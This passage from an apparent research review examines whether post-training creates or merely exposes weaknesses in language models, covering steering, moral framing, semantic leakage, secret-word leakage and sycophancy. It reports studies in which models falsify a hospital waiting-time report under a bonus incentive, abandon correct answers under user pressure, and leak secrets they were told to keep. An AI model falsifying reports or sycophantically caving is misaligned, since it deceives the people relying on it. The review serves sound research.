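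$$H=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{A}+\frac{1}{F}+\frac{1}{I}}$$

which is low whenever any one of the three is low.

Steering clearly works in the instruct models. When Xu asked Gemma 2 9B for a technical explanation, its responses averaged 3.22 without steering and 3.94 with it. Simply asking for an analogy produced a higher average, 4.54. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, and subtracting the direction from prompts that invite analogies made the analogies worse. Fifteen human raters, who didn't know which responses Xu had steered, gave the analogies in steered responses 3.16 on average and those in plain explanations 1.32. The judge model scored plain explanations by the same three models much higher, averaging 2.66 to 2.79, so the automatic scores probably understate the effect of steering.

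Xu then searched for the best layer in each base model in the same way. The first three columns of numbers come from the 100 concepts he used for this search, and the last comes from the final test:

| Pair | Base, steered | Instruct, steered | Gap | Gain from steering in the instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 2.14 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 2.54 | 0.71 |
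| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Xu concludes that every base model contains the analogy direction, but that it becomes usable in proportion to how many instructions the model was trained on. He says Gemma's base models were trained on none and Qwen's on many, so post-training had to build all of the connection that makes the direction usable in Gemma, but very little of it in Qwen. He takes this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

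### What the gaps measure

The gap compares the quality of the steered responses, not how much steering improved them. Measuring the improvement would require the base models' scores without steering, which Xu doesn't report. The last column shows that even if steering did nothing in the Gemma base models, the difference in its effect would account for only 0.5 to 0.8 points of their gaps, because steering added only that much in the instruct models. The remaining 1.2 to 1.8 points would be there without steering.

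The likely source of those points is the instruction-following score, on which the Gemma base models got about 1.2 out of 5 under all conditions. Even with perfect analogies in perfect prose, their harmonic mean could not have exceeded

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1.2}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}}\approx 2.43$$

which is 1.1 to 1.5 points below the steered instruct models. Over half of each Gemma gap was therefore unavoidable, however well the direction worked.

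The small Qwen gaps have the same problem. The steered 14B base model scored 3.05, but the 14B instruct model scored 2.98 on the final test without any steering. The base model may simply explain things about as well as the instruct model, whether or not steering had any effect. The gap of 0.09 between the steered models also depends on using the instruct model's score of 3.14 from the layer search. That model scored 3.78 in the final test, where Xu had picked the best steering strength. If 3.78 better reflects what steering can do in that model, the gap might be several times larger, unless the base model would have improved as well.

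Xu answers that Qwen's base models can follow instructions, so their results separate access to the analogy direction from general incapability. But that skill probably comes from the same exposure, so the comparison can't tell the two apart. Llama 3.1's result weakens the exposure explanation. Xu lists its base training as pure next-token prediction, the same as Gemma's, yet its base model scored 2.35, well above all three Gemma models. He suggests that Llama's training data falls between Gemma's and Qwen's, but his only evidence is the result he is trying to explain.

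It isn't clear that the Gemma base models contain a meaningful direction for analogy. Xu's evidence is a vector he got by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for another. Any two sets of prompts with different wording have different averages, so he would have got a vector even if the models responded only to the word "analogy". A probe tested on new wordings would be better evidence. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, one could give the base models the beginning of an explanation and count how often their continuations contain an analogy, with and without steering.

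Xu offers two further measures to support the gradient. The first is the cosine similarity between the base model's analogy direction and the instruct model's, which is 0.94 to 0.97 in Qwen and 0.37 to 0.66 in Gemma. Llama should fall between them but has the lowest value, 0.30. Each figure is also the maximum over all pairings of a base-model layer with an instruct-model layer. When Xu compared both models at the layer where steering worked best in the instruct model, the order no longer held. Gemma 2 27B had the highest similarity of the seven pairs (0.55), and Qwen 2.5 32B had the lowest (0.17).

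The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero if steering changes nothing. It stayed at or below 0.018 in the Gemma 2 9B base model, and Xu infers that the direction is inert there. It was only 0.004 in Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, where he infers that the direction is already built into the model and steering only reinforces it. If a low value can mean either, it isn't a useful diagnostic. Xu also contradicts his results in the discussion section, where he describes the KL divergence in Gemma's base models as high, with steering reaching the output but producing noise. Comparing the analogy direction with random vectors of equal length in each base model would help show whether the direction is inert or disruptive, but Xu ran that control only on the 9B Gemma instruct model.

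### Sympathetic and condemning versions of a story

Base models were difficult for Xu to test because they had to write a whole explanation before anyone could score it. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz avoided this in *Decoded but Unused* (2026) by scoring only the next token. They wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They then asked whether the actions were justified and compared the scores of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The shift for a dilemma is how much the sympathetic version raises "Yes" relative to "No", compared with the condemning version.

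Their matched pair was Gemma 3 4B. To see whether the difference between versions points towards the verdict inside the model, they computed, at each layer ℓ,

$$\rho(\ell)=\cos\left(\bar S_\ell-\bar C_\ell,\;u_{\mathrm{Yes}}-u_{\mathrm{No}}\right)$$

where S̄ and C̄ are the average residual streams at the last token of the sympathetic and condemning prompts, and u stands for a row of the unembedding matrix.

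| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift towards "Yes" (logits) | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Alignment ρ at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Konrad and colleagues conclude that the base model represents the framing but doesn't use it, and that instruction tuning changes how the model reads out the representation. They emphasise that the alignment is 8.4 times larger in the instruct model. That ratio is less precise than it sounds, because the base model's value is close to the typical value for two random vectors, about 0.02. If the base model's value had been 0.01, the ratio would have been about 31 and the conclusion would have been the same.

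Konrad and colleagues provide good evidence that the instruct model uses the framing. When they copied its residual stream at layer 20 from a condemning run into the matching sympathetic run, the verdict moved 89% of the way towards the condemning one. Copying in the other direction moved it 52% of the way towards the sympathetic one. Replacing the output of ten attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) with its average cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads left it at about 12.4.

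A single average direction doesn't seem to account for the effect, though. *Shingeki no Features*, a related study on Konrad's website, used 40 of these stories' dilemmas with the same model family and size, and found that steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference in verdicts. In *Decoded but Unused*, eliminating most of the shift required removing four dimensions of framing information. The alignment in the table uses only the average direction, so it is a rough indicator of what the model does.

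All these interventions were on the instruct model. The claim about the base model rests on the missing shift and the missing alignment, which are not fully independent. At the last layer, apart from a rescaling step, the difference between the scores of "Yes" and "No" is the dot product of the residual stream with the direction used to compute ρ. So if the framing doesn't change the scores, the alignment there has to be near zero.

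Two less interesting explanations could account for both. The base model may not have treated the prompt as a question to be answered with "Yes" or "No". Konrad and colleagues don't report how much probability it placed on those two words, the check Laubrock used to exclude unsuitable conditions. The base model's scores for "Yes" and "No" also hardly changed with the version of the story it had read. The confidence interval for its average shift (−0.09 to 0.16) implies a typical shift of only about 0.6 logits per dilemma in either direction, compared with more than ten in the instruct model.

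The other possibility is a software fault that Konrad and colleagues describe. Loading Gemma 3 in the standard way can silently replace the unembedding matrix with random numbers, which they warn makes the alignment indistinguishable from noise at every layer. The fault would also remove any systematic shift in the verdict but leave the probe's accuracy unchanged, because the probe reads the residual stream before the matrix is applied. They found this same pattern in the base model. They say they used their own loading code to avoid the fault, and there is no particular reason to doubt this, but a sample of ordinary text from the base model would have shown whether the matrix had loaded correctly.

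The probe's 92% accuracy is also weak evidence of moral understanding. Accuracy was at least 85% at every layer of both models, including the earliest, so the classifier may mainly detect that sympathetic and condemning texts use different words. In *Shingeki no Features*, the best accuracy after controlling for writing style was 80%, which is still well above chance, but the study's summary describes only one Gemma model and no comparison with a base version.

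Repeating the comparison on more pairs would be easy, since Konrad and colleagues' whole set of experiments on one pair takes about three hours on a single GPU. The instruct models showed a positive shift in all three families they tried, but they tested the base version of only one model, Gemma 3 4B. Though they call this the only suitable public pair they know of, Xu compared seven of their other instruct models with the base versions.

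### Is the framing irrelevant to the verdict?

Some of the versions differ in what happens as well as in tone, so a shift of 12 logits is less alarming than it would be if only the tone differed. In the *Game of Thrones* example that Konrad and colleagues print in full, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. He doesn't hesitate in the sympathetic version, while in the condemning version he doesn't understand what the family he serves is asking, he couldn't have refused, and the family leaves him there. In a question about whether "these actions" are justified, the phrase naturally refers to the servant's sacrifice in the first version and to the family's conduct in the second, so a person could consistently answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

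The exceptions also suggest that the model responds to content. In 17 dilemmas the sympathetic version made the instruct model's verdict harsher, and in 15 of these a wrongdoer recounts their own crime. When Konrad and colleagues held length, register and emotional vocabulary constant in a control on ten dilemmas, the shift was still 10.78 logits. This rules out the crudest effects of style, but not differences in the facts. The study therefore shows that post-training made one model's yes-or-no verdict depend on the story, but perhaps only part of that dependence is a vulnerability as defined here.

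### Base models that give moral verdicts

Base models can distinguish better conduct from worse when the prompt is text to complete. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested seven matched pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts paired similar phrases, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", each followed by "is morally". The score was the probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. In every model, base or instruct, the better act scored at least 0.02 higher in 57 or more of the 80 moral pairs.

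This result required a carefully designed prompt. In an early test, Llama 3.2 1B put only 2% to 16% of the probability on evaluative words when the prompt didn't include the word "morally". Adding two example sentences at the start, one about something good and one about something bad, raised the figure to between 31% and 63%.

To find out which attention heads produce the verdict, Liga and colleagues copied each head's output from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one and measured the change in the score. They then expressed the effect e of head h on pair i as a share of the total:

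$$\mathrm{share}_{ih}=\frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|}$$

Averaging these shares over moral pairs gives each model a profile of how much each head contributes. The profiles of a base model and its instruct version correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. The overall size of the effects changed much more, falling by 48% in Llama 3.2 1B and 46% in Qwen2.5 3B but rising by 13% and 20% in the two larger Qwen models. Five of the seven instruct models had smaller effects than their base models, whereas one would expect larger effects if post-training had created the connection between moral content and the verdict.

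The heads are not specific to morality. The ten most important ones in each model accounted for about the same share of the effect when the phrases were about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. Removing them also eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct on 400 moral scenarios from an existing benchmark. So base models seem to have a working mechanism for judging conduct in general, and post-training mostly preserves its layout.

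Liga and colleagues gave the instruct models plain text without the chat format. This allows a fair comparison on identical prompts, but it would miss anything post-training attaches to the chat markers. The missing format could also explain why some effects shrank. An instruct model outside its usual format may put less probability on the 28 answer words, which would make all effects smaller.

Liga and colleagues compared different acts, while Konrad and colleagues compared different accounts of one event, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, Liga and colleagues' study makes the prompt the most likely reason that Gemma's base model showed no shift. Ending each of the 100 stories with "What they did was morally" and measuring the shift again would test this. If the base model then judged the condemning version more harshly, it had been using the framing all along.

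### One small model whose geometry changed

The stable profiles are consistent with *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), which looked only at how models represent emotions. Jeong ran short passages describing 21 emotional states through six base models and their instruct versions, and computed an average vector for each state. The cosines between all pairs of these vectors show which emotions a model represents similarly. The base and instruct models' cosines correlated at 0.92 to 0.985 in five of the six families, but at only 0.19 in Gemma 3 1B.

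Jeong suggests that post-training reorganises only representations that pretraining has left immature. In Gemma's base model, the residual streams for unrelated neutral sentences pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997. Steering the base model towards an emotion produced empty responses or a single repeated word, while the instruct model wrote coherent text about the feeling. If Jeong is right, post-training would have created structure here, which would be unexpected under the superficial alignment hypothesis.

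The measurements are shaky, however. Jeong ran the models at 16-bit precision, and the Gemma base model returned no valid numbers from about layer 12 of 26. Jeong compared each model at the layer where its emotions were furthest apart, which was layer 15 in the instruct model and layer 9 in the base model, where layer 15 had no valid result to consider. The low correlation may therefore come from comparing two different depths of the network. The base model also doesn't match Jeong's description of an immature representation, one that barely distinguishes the emotions. Its cosines varied more than those of any other model in the study, and post-training halved the variation. Jeong acknowledges the numerical problem and recommends repeating the extraction at another precision. Until someone does, Gemma 3 1B is weak evidence that post-training can build a new geometry.

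In the other five families, emotion geometry predicts little about behaviour. Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user in eight of ten conversations, and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct did so in two of ten, yet their emotion geometries correlated at 0.81.

### Same base model, different post-training

Even if a model's capacity for moral judgment is largely in place before post-training, how developers train the assistant could still determine whether it acts on that judgment. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested this with 248 scenarios in which breaking a norm would bring some advantage. In one, a hospital's average waiting time is 38 minutes, and it will get a bonus that covers three jobs if the average is below 30. In one conversation, the model says what an employee named Dana should report. In another, the model plays Dana and chooses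 what to report. Olmo 3 7B Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but as Dana it reported 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

In 19% of 126 scenarios, Olmo 3 mostly chose an option it had judged wrong. Reblitz-Richardson had selected scenarios in which the model's own actions showed some temptation, so this rate doesn't apply to scenarios in general. The incentive also accounts for only part of the 19%. When irrelevant details replaced it, the rate was still 10%, probably because the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately. In scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the incentive added 10 percentage points, though the interval reaches zero (0 to 19). A more sensitive measure, based on the probability of the forbidden option, rose by 5.4 points (2.1 to 8.6). The increase was larger, at 7.9 points, in scenarios where the model gave the same judgment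 across four wordings, so indecision is unlikely to explain it.

Such a gap fits the definition of a vulnerability rather well, since the model's own judgment is that the incentive shouldn't decide the matter. Of the five instruct models in the study, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the gap. The test detected no gap in Qwen2.5 7B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (tested without its usual reasoning) or Tülu 3. The Tülu 3 result is the most informative because the Allen Institute for AI made that model from the same base model that Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the difference between the two must come from post-training.

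In Olmo 3, the gap was already present after SFT. DPO didn't widen it, and reinforcement learning widened it slightly, perhaps only by making the model more certain of its choices. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a study of 13 open models, reports that the internal directions behind moral judgments can be recovered from base models, and that SFT reshapes them rather than later preference training. Together with Laubrock's results, this suggests that researchers studying alignment's side effects should examine SFT at least as closely as RLHF.

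These results are compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the word "superficial" is misleading. Two assistants can draw on the same pretrained knowledge of right and wrong and still differ in whether a bonus leads them to falsify a report. Reasoning about the stakes before acting moved both Olmo 3 and Llama back towards their own judgments, so the relevant knowledge was available to them. But in scenarios where obeying a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, the same reasoning pushed Olmo 3 towards obeying the rule.

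The comparison between Llama and Tülu 3 doesn't show whether Meta's training created the gap or the Allen Institute's removed one that the base model would have shown. A test of the base model has to use plain text, which Reblitz-Richardson found can distort the result. Without their chat format, both of the Allen Institute's models showed a gap of the opposite sign even when nothing was at stake, while Meta's did not. This problem may also affect the comparison by Liga and colleagues. Giving a base model and an instruct model identical text removes one confound, but it can make the instruct model behave differently than it does for its users.

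## Irrelevant words in the prompt that colour the answer

Completing a sentence, a natural task for a base model, is the simplest way to show that an irrelevant word can affect an answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". They call this semantic leakage. The link between yellow and school buses is obvious, unlike the link between 087 and owls in the number effect, which has no apparent meaning, but liking yellow is no reason to think someone drives a school bus.

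The paper's other examples are similar. When the prompt said that a man likes koalas, GPT-4o gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. In another completion, a woman who got cold feet before speaking hurt her ankle the next day. When the user wanted a recipe to cook in a blue pan, the model suggested blueberry pancakes.

To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts and paired each with a control prompt that leaves out the irrelevant concept. For the koala prompt, the control is just "His favorite food is". They then used automatic measures of similarity in meaning to compare the concept c with the completion of the test prompt and with the completion of the control:

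$$L=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(c,\text{test})>\mathrm{sim}(c,\text{control})\\ 0.5 & \text{if they are equal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The leak rate is the average of L. If the concept has no influence, the two completions are equally likely to be closer to it, so the expected leak rate is 50%.

The leak rate measures how often completions move towards the concept, not how far. Most controls also lack a first sentence, which was a problem with the baseline for the number effect too. A control such as "He likes penguins" would show how much of the effect is specific to koalas.

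### What post-training adds

Gonen and colleagues tested five pairs of base and instruct models from Meta's Llama family. These are the leak rates according to one of their three similarity measures, BERTScore:

| Pair | Base | Instruct | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% | 8.5 |
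| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% | 4.7 |

The instruct model leaked more than the base model in every pair, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the 13B pair. The other two measures show a gap in the same direction, though for the 13B pair it shrinks to 0.1 points on one of them. But the base models already average 70%, which is 20 points above chance, and post-training adds fewer than 5 points. So about four-fifths of the instruct models' leakage above chance is already present in the base models.

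Gonen and colleagues suspect that instruct models leak more because fine-tuning rewards specific, informative text. "Teacher" would fit almost anyone, while "school bus driver" at least seems to respond to the prompt. They did not test this explanation. Researchers could check whether preferred responses leak more than rejected ones where developers have published their preference data.

Post-training could also increase leakage just by making a model's answers less varied. Gonen and colleagues found that Llama models generally leak more at lower temperatures. The temperature T is a setting that divides every token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If "yellow" raises the score of one answer by δ relative to another, it multiplies the odds between them by

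$$e^{\delta/T}$$

With δ = 1, this is 1.9 at a temperature of 1.5 and 7.4 at 0.5. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) cites two studies to support the view that aligned models add little randomness of their own. If post-training acts like a lower temperature, the same association will have a larger effect on the answer. The leak rates in the table are also averages over temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and at 1.5 a base model may write text too random to reflect anything in the prompt. It would be better to compare the two models at settings where their answers are about equally varied.

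Gonen and colleagues collected human ratings only for instruct models, so the ratings can't be used to compare instruct models with base models. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, the leak rate was 66.7% by human rating and 71% to 77% by the automatic measures. The automatic measures can wrongly count a partial repetition of the prompt as leakage. If instruct models repeat the prompt more often than base models do, this may explain some of the gap between them.

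### When the sentence is about someone else

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether leakage occurs only because models infer a consistent picture of one person from very little information. It used prompts about two different people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", and ran 246 concepts through four pairs of base and instruct models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All nine models still leaked well above chance, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

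Chen and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't come from building a profile of one person. That seems right, but the model may still be treating the two sentences as parts of a coherent text. Writers rarely mention Henry's koalas just before Michael's dinner unless the two are connected, so a model trained to continue text could learn to treat them as related.

They also found that, across the nine models, prompts in which a person merely encounters something stereotypically feminine, such as a cosmetics store, raised the share of answers that the person is female from 14% to 35%.

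In the four base models, Chen and colleagues also measured the odds of words such as "She" against words such as "He" right after the first sentence. Merely encountering a gendered concept multiplied the odds in the stereotyped direction by about 1.9, and engaging with it, for example by shopping at the store, multiplied them by about 2.2. They couldn't run this test on the instruct models, which gave almost no probability to those words there, probably because of the chat format. The lack of a result for the instruct models is therefore not evidence that post-training removed the bias.

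### Gloomy sentences and gloomy answers

Irrelevant sentences can affect the tone of an answer as well as its content. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, call this effect on tone expression leakage. They put a cheerful or gloomy sentence before an unrelated, unfinished one, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". A sentiment classifier scored the completions produced with and without the first sentence. They counted a case as leakage if the added sentence made its sentiment more probable in the completion, and they treated a leakage rate of 50% as chance.

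They used 60 hand-written items and 200 that they assembled automatically from sentences on the web:

| Pair | Hand-written, base | Hand-written, instruct | Automatic, base | Automatic, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73% | 73% | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 67% | 64% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 65% | 61% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 77% | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70% | 73% | 73% | 75% |
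| Qwen2.5 3B | 68% | 67% | 71% | 69% |

On the automatic items, the instruct model leaked more in five of six pairs, but on the hand-written items it did so in only two. Köprü and colleagues accordingly write in one place that instruct models are better at disregarding irrelevant sentiment, and in another that instruction tuning may make models more sensitive to it. Their significance tests don't show which claim is right, because they compare completions with and without the added sentence rather than base models with instruct models. The hand-written set also has only 120 scored prompts, so differences of a few points could be noise.

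The prompts may partly explain the disagreement. Köprü and colleagues put "Complete the sentence" before the hand-written items, for base and instruct models alike, but apparently not before the automatic ones. An instruct model might attend less to the first sentence when it has an explicit task. This is a guess, since the two sets also contain different sentences. Running both sets with and without the instruction would show whether the instruction matters.

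When the instruct models were told to ignore irrelevant information, leakage on the hand-written items fell in two models, rose in two and stayed the same in two. On the automatic items, it fell slightly in two and rose in four, by as much as 11 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The instruction doesn't identify the irrelevant part, and a model that has to continue a text could reasonably treat the opening sentence as relevant.

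### Small models that ignore the prompt

In the Llama instruct models, expression leakage on the automatic items fell from 80% at 1B to 66% at 8B. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) found roughly the opposite for semantic leakage in Qwen2.5 instruct models. On the original 109 prompts, the BERTScore leak rate was 69% at 0.5B, 75% at 1.5B, 83% at 3B and 75% at 7B. On 720 new prompts about colours, the smallest model again leaked least and the 3B model most.

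In Smilga's examples, the 0.5B model often wrote the same continuation whatever the first sentence was. The woman in one prompt saw a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. The 3B model tended to copy the colour, so a cake with tangerine orange icing got tangerine orange candles. A model can therefore have a low leak rate because it ignores its context, or a high one because it simply repeats the colour.

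The disagreement extends beyond tone versus content. Köprü and colleagues also measured semantic leakage in three of the same Qwen instruct models, and on their automatic items it fell with model size, from 91% at 0.5B to 79% at 3B. The two studies used different prompts and generation settings, so neither establishes a general rule about size.

Smilga didn't test base models, partly because the small ones rarely produced meaningful text. If a base model rambles, its leak rate will tend towards 50%, whatever associations it has learned.

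### Secrets that shape a story

A word can also leak into the answer when the model has been told to keep it out. Holtzman and West gave seven recent assistants a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model, by default another copy of the writer, then read two stories written with different secrets and chose the one that matched a given word, so chance accuracy is 50%. Since both stories come from prompts with a secret, this test avoids the problem of the missing first sentence.

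Although none of the stories contained the secret word, the reader chose correctly 64% to 79% of the time for Llama 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4. When the secret was "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reader was right only 42% and 45% of the time, significantly below chance, apparently because their stories resembled the secret less than the other story did.

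When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every theme and image associated with the word, six of the seven scored between 9% and 30%. When hiding "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws plates and drives too fast. This avoidance requires a model to interpret the instruction and act on it, so it probably occurs mainly in models that have learned to follow instructions.

Holtzman and West write that telling a model not to reveal something "forces it to leak", but their own control suggests that the ordinary secrecy instruction doesn't cause the leak. They gave five models only "Your word is" and the word, and the reader was right 97% to 100% of the time for four of them and 78% for Opus. Adding the secrecy instruction reduced the reader's accuracy for the four and made no difference for Opus. The control isn't ideal, because a writer who is told "Your word is violin" and then asked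 for a story might reasonably write about a violin. A fairer control would mention the word in passing.

Leakage also requires a task that gives the model some freedom in what it writes. For short jokes, accuracy was between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the secret had little room to affect the output. In the Llama family, Holtzman and West found no leakage at 3B and 8B but 84% accuracy at 70B. If the small models also had to read their own stories, as was the default, they may have leaked the secret but failed to detect it.

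*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a much weaker form of the same effect. Models told not to mention a concept never named it, but their text was still slightly closer in meaning to that concept than text written without the concept in the prompt (d = 0.23). The result was similar when the instruction described the concept without naming it (d = 0.19), so the influence doesn't depend on the word appearing in the prompt.

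### Stronger instructions and more leakage

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, studied secret numbers. They told models to keep a random number private, and trained a separate classifier to infer its digits from the models' replies to harmless requests. Guessing would get 10% of digits right. They trained the classifier on replies given under one standard instruction and then tested it under other wordings. For two-digit numbers, the share of digits it got right was:

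| Model | One-line request | Standard instruction | Long formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 43% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 42% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 70% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 5% | 5% | 6% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, the more forceful the instruction to protect the number, the easier the number was to infer. Fairoze and colleagues think this is because the models avoid the number even where it would normally turn up by chance, and the avoidance is a clue. In another experiment, they put several numbers in the prompt and labelled one as secret. The classifier could recover only that one, so a number's presence in the prompt isn't enough to make it recoverable.

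The percentages are rough, since they come from ten test numbers and a single run. The classifier's training can't explain the whole trend, though, because the classifier did better under the formal policy than under the instruction it was trained on. Emphasis made no consistent difference for Gemini, and GPT-5.4 nano didn't leak under any wording. So a model can go through post-training without acquiring this weakness, at least in a form the classifier could detect.

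Fairoze and colleagues also followed one model, Olmo 3 32B Think, through its post-training. They measured how uncertain the classifier remained about a two-digit number, on a scale where 0 bits means certainty and

$$\log_2 100\approx 6.64\ \text{bits}$$

means that it learned nothing. The uncertainty was 2.91 bits for the base model and 1.37 after the last stage. SFT reduced it by 0.98 bits and reinforcement learning by 0.52, while DPO made almost no difference. As in Laubrock's and Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, SFT seems to matter at least as much as the later stages. But the classifier had already gained 3.7 bits of information from the base model's replies, about 70% of the 5.3 it gained from the final model's.

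The base model's result is hard to interpret. Fairoze and colleagues don't state how they prompted the model, and Olmo 3's base training deliberately included instruction data. The leak could also take opposite forms at different stages, since the base model might ignore the secrecy instruction and copy the secret number into its replies, while the final model might avoid the number. Either behaviour would help the classifier, so the measure can't distinguish them, but counting how often each checkpoint writes the number would.

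### A new channel or more use of the prompt

The tests of semantic leakage were reasonably fair to the base models, because Gonen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues gave them sentences to complete. The models leaked well above chance. Leakage therefore can't have originated in post-training, unless instruction data in the base models' training caused it. That is unlikely to explain the result for every model, and particularly unlikely for the Llama 2 models from 2023.

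Post-training may have made the channel stronger as part of making models use their prompts more. To find out, one could add a relevant sentence to some prompts ("He is terrified of heights. He works as a") and an irrelevant one to others, and measure how much each changes the answer in both models. If D is the average size of the change, the useful comparison is between

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{irrelevant}}^{\mathrm{instruct}}}{D_{\mathrm{irrelevant}}^{\mathrm{base}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{D_{\mathrm{relevant}}^{\mathrm{instruct}}}{D_{\mathrm{relevant}}^{\mathrm{base}}}$$

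If the two ratios are about equal, the extra leakage is a side effect of relying more on the whole prompt. If the first is larger, post-training has made the model worse at ignoring irrelevant words. None of these studies makes this comparison.

It also isn't clear that all leakage in a base model is a fault. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a connection stronger than one would expect in natural text, but their control prompts don't measure how strong the connection is in natural text. A base model's completions are a decent estimate of how often human writers would follow "yellow" with something yellow. By that standard, much of the 20 points above chance may be accurate prediction, and the 5 points that post-training adds are more suspicious. But when a user asks an assistant to guess someone's occupation, a favourite colour should hardly matter, even if the same association would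 help predict how a story continues.

The avoidance of secrets is more likely to come from post-training, because it seems to depend on obeying an instruction. No one has yet tested this properly in a base model. A researcher could show the base model a series of short texts, each preceded by a word its writer had to avoid, then give it a new word and let it write the next text. If its text moved away from the forbidden word in the same way as an assistant's, the avoidance would not require post-training.

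## Giving way to peers and users

Prompts often contain a user's opinion or another model's answer. Unlike colours and secret words, which can also influence a model, these are claims about what the answer should be. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking even when they are wrong, is the weakness researchers most often blame on RLHF.

### The case against human feedback

Perez and colleagues (2022) wrote test questions that begin with a user describing their own views, and found that Anthropic's models tended to choose the answer that user would like. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary tasks. All five have long since been superseded. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user replied "I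 don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged like this, and Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined what the feedback rewards. They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the better response of each pair. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

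$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response crowdworkers chose, although they also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

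Training can turn even a six-point preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable response 56% of the time, other things being equal. A reward model that fits their choices scores that response higher by ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24. If RLHF or DPO then reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds of the agreeable response are multiplied by

$$e^{0.24/\beta}$$

where β is the constant in the DPO loss, which controls how far the model can move from its reference copy. With β = 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold, and a model that wrongly agreed in 10% of cases would do so in about 55%. With β = 0.5, it would do so in 15%. In practice, other features of a response count too. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

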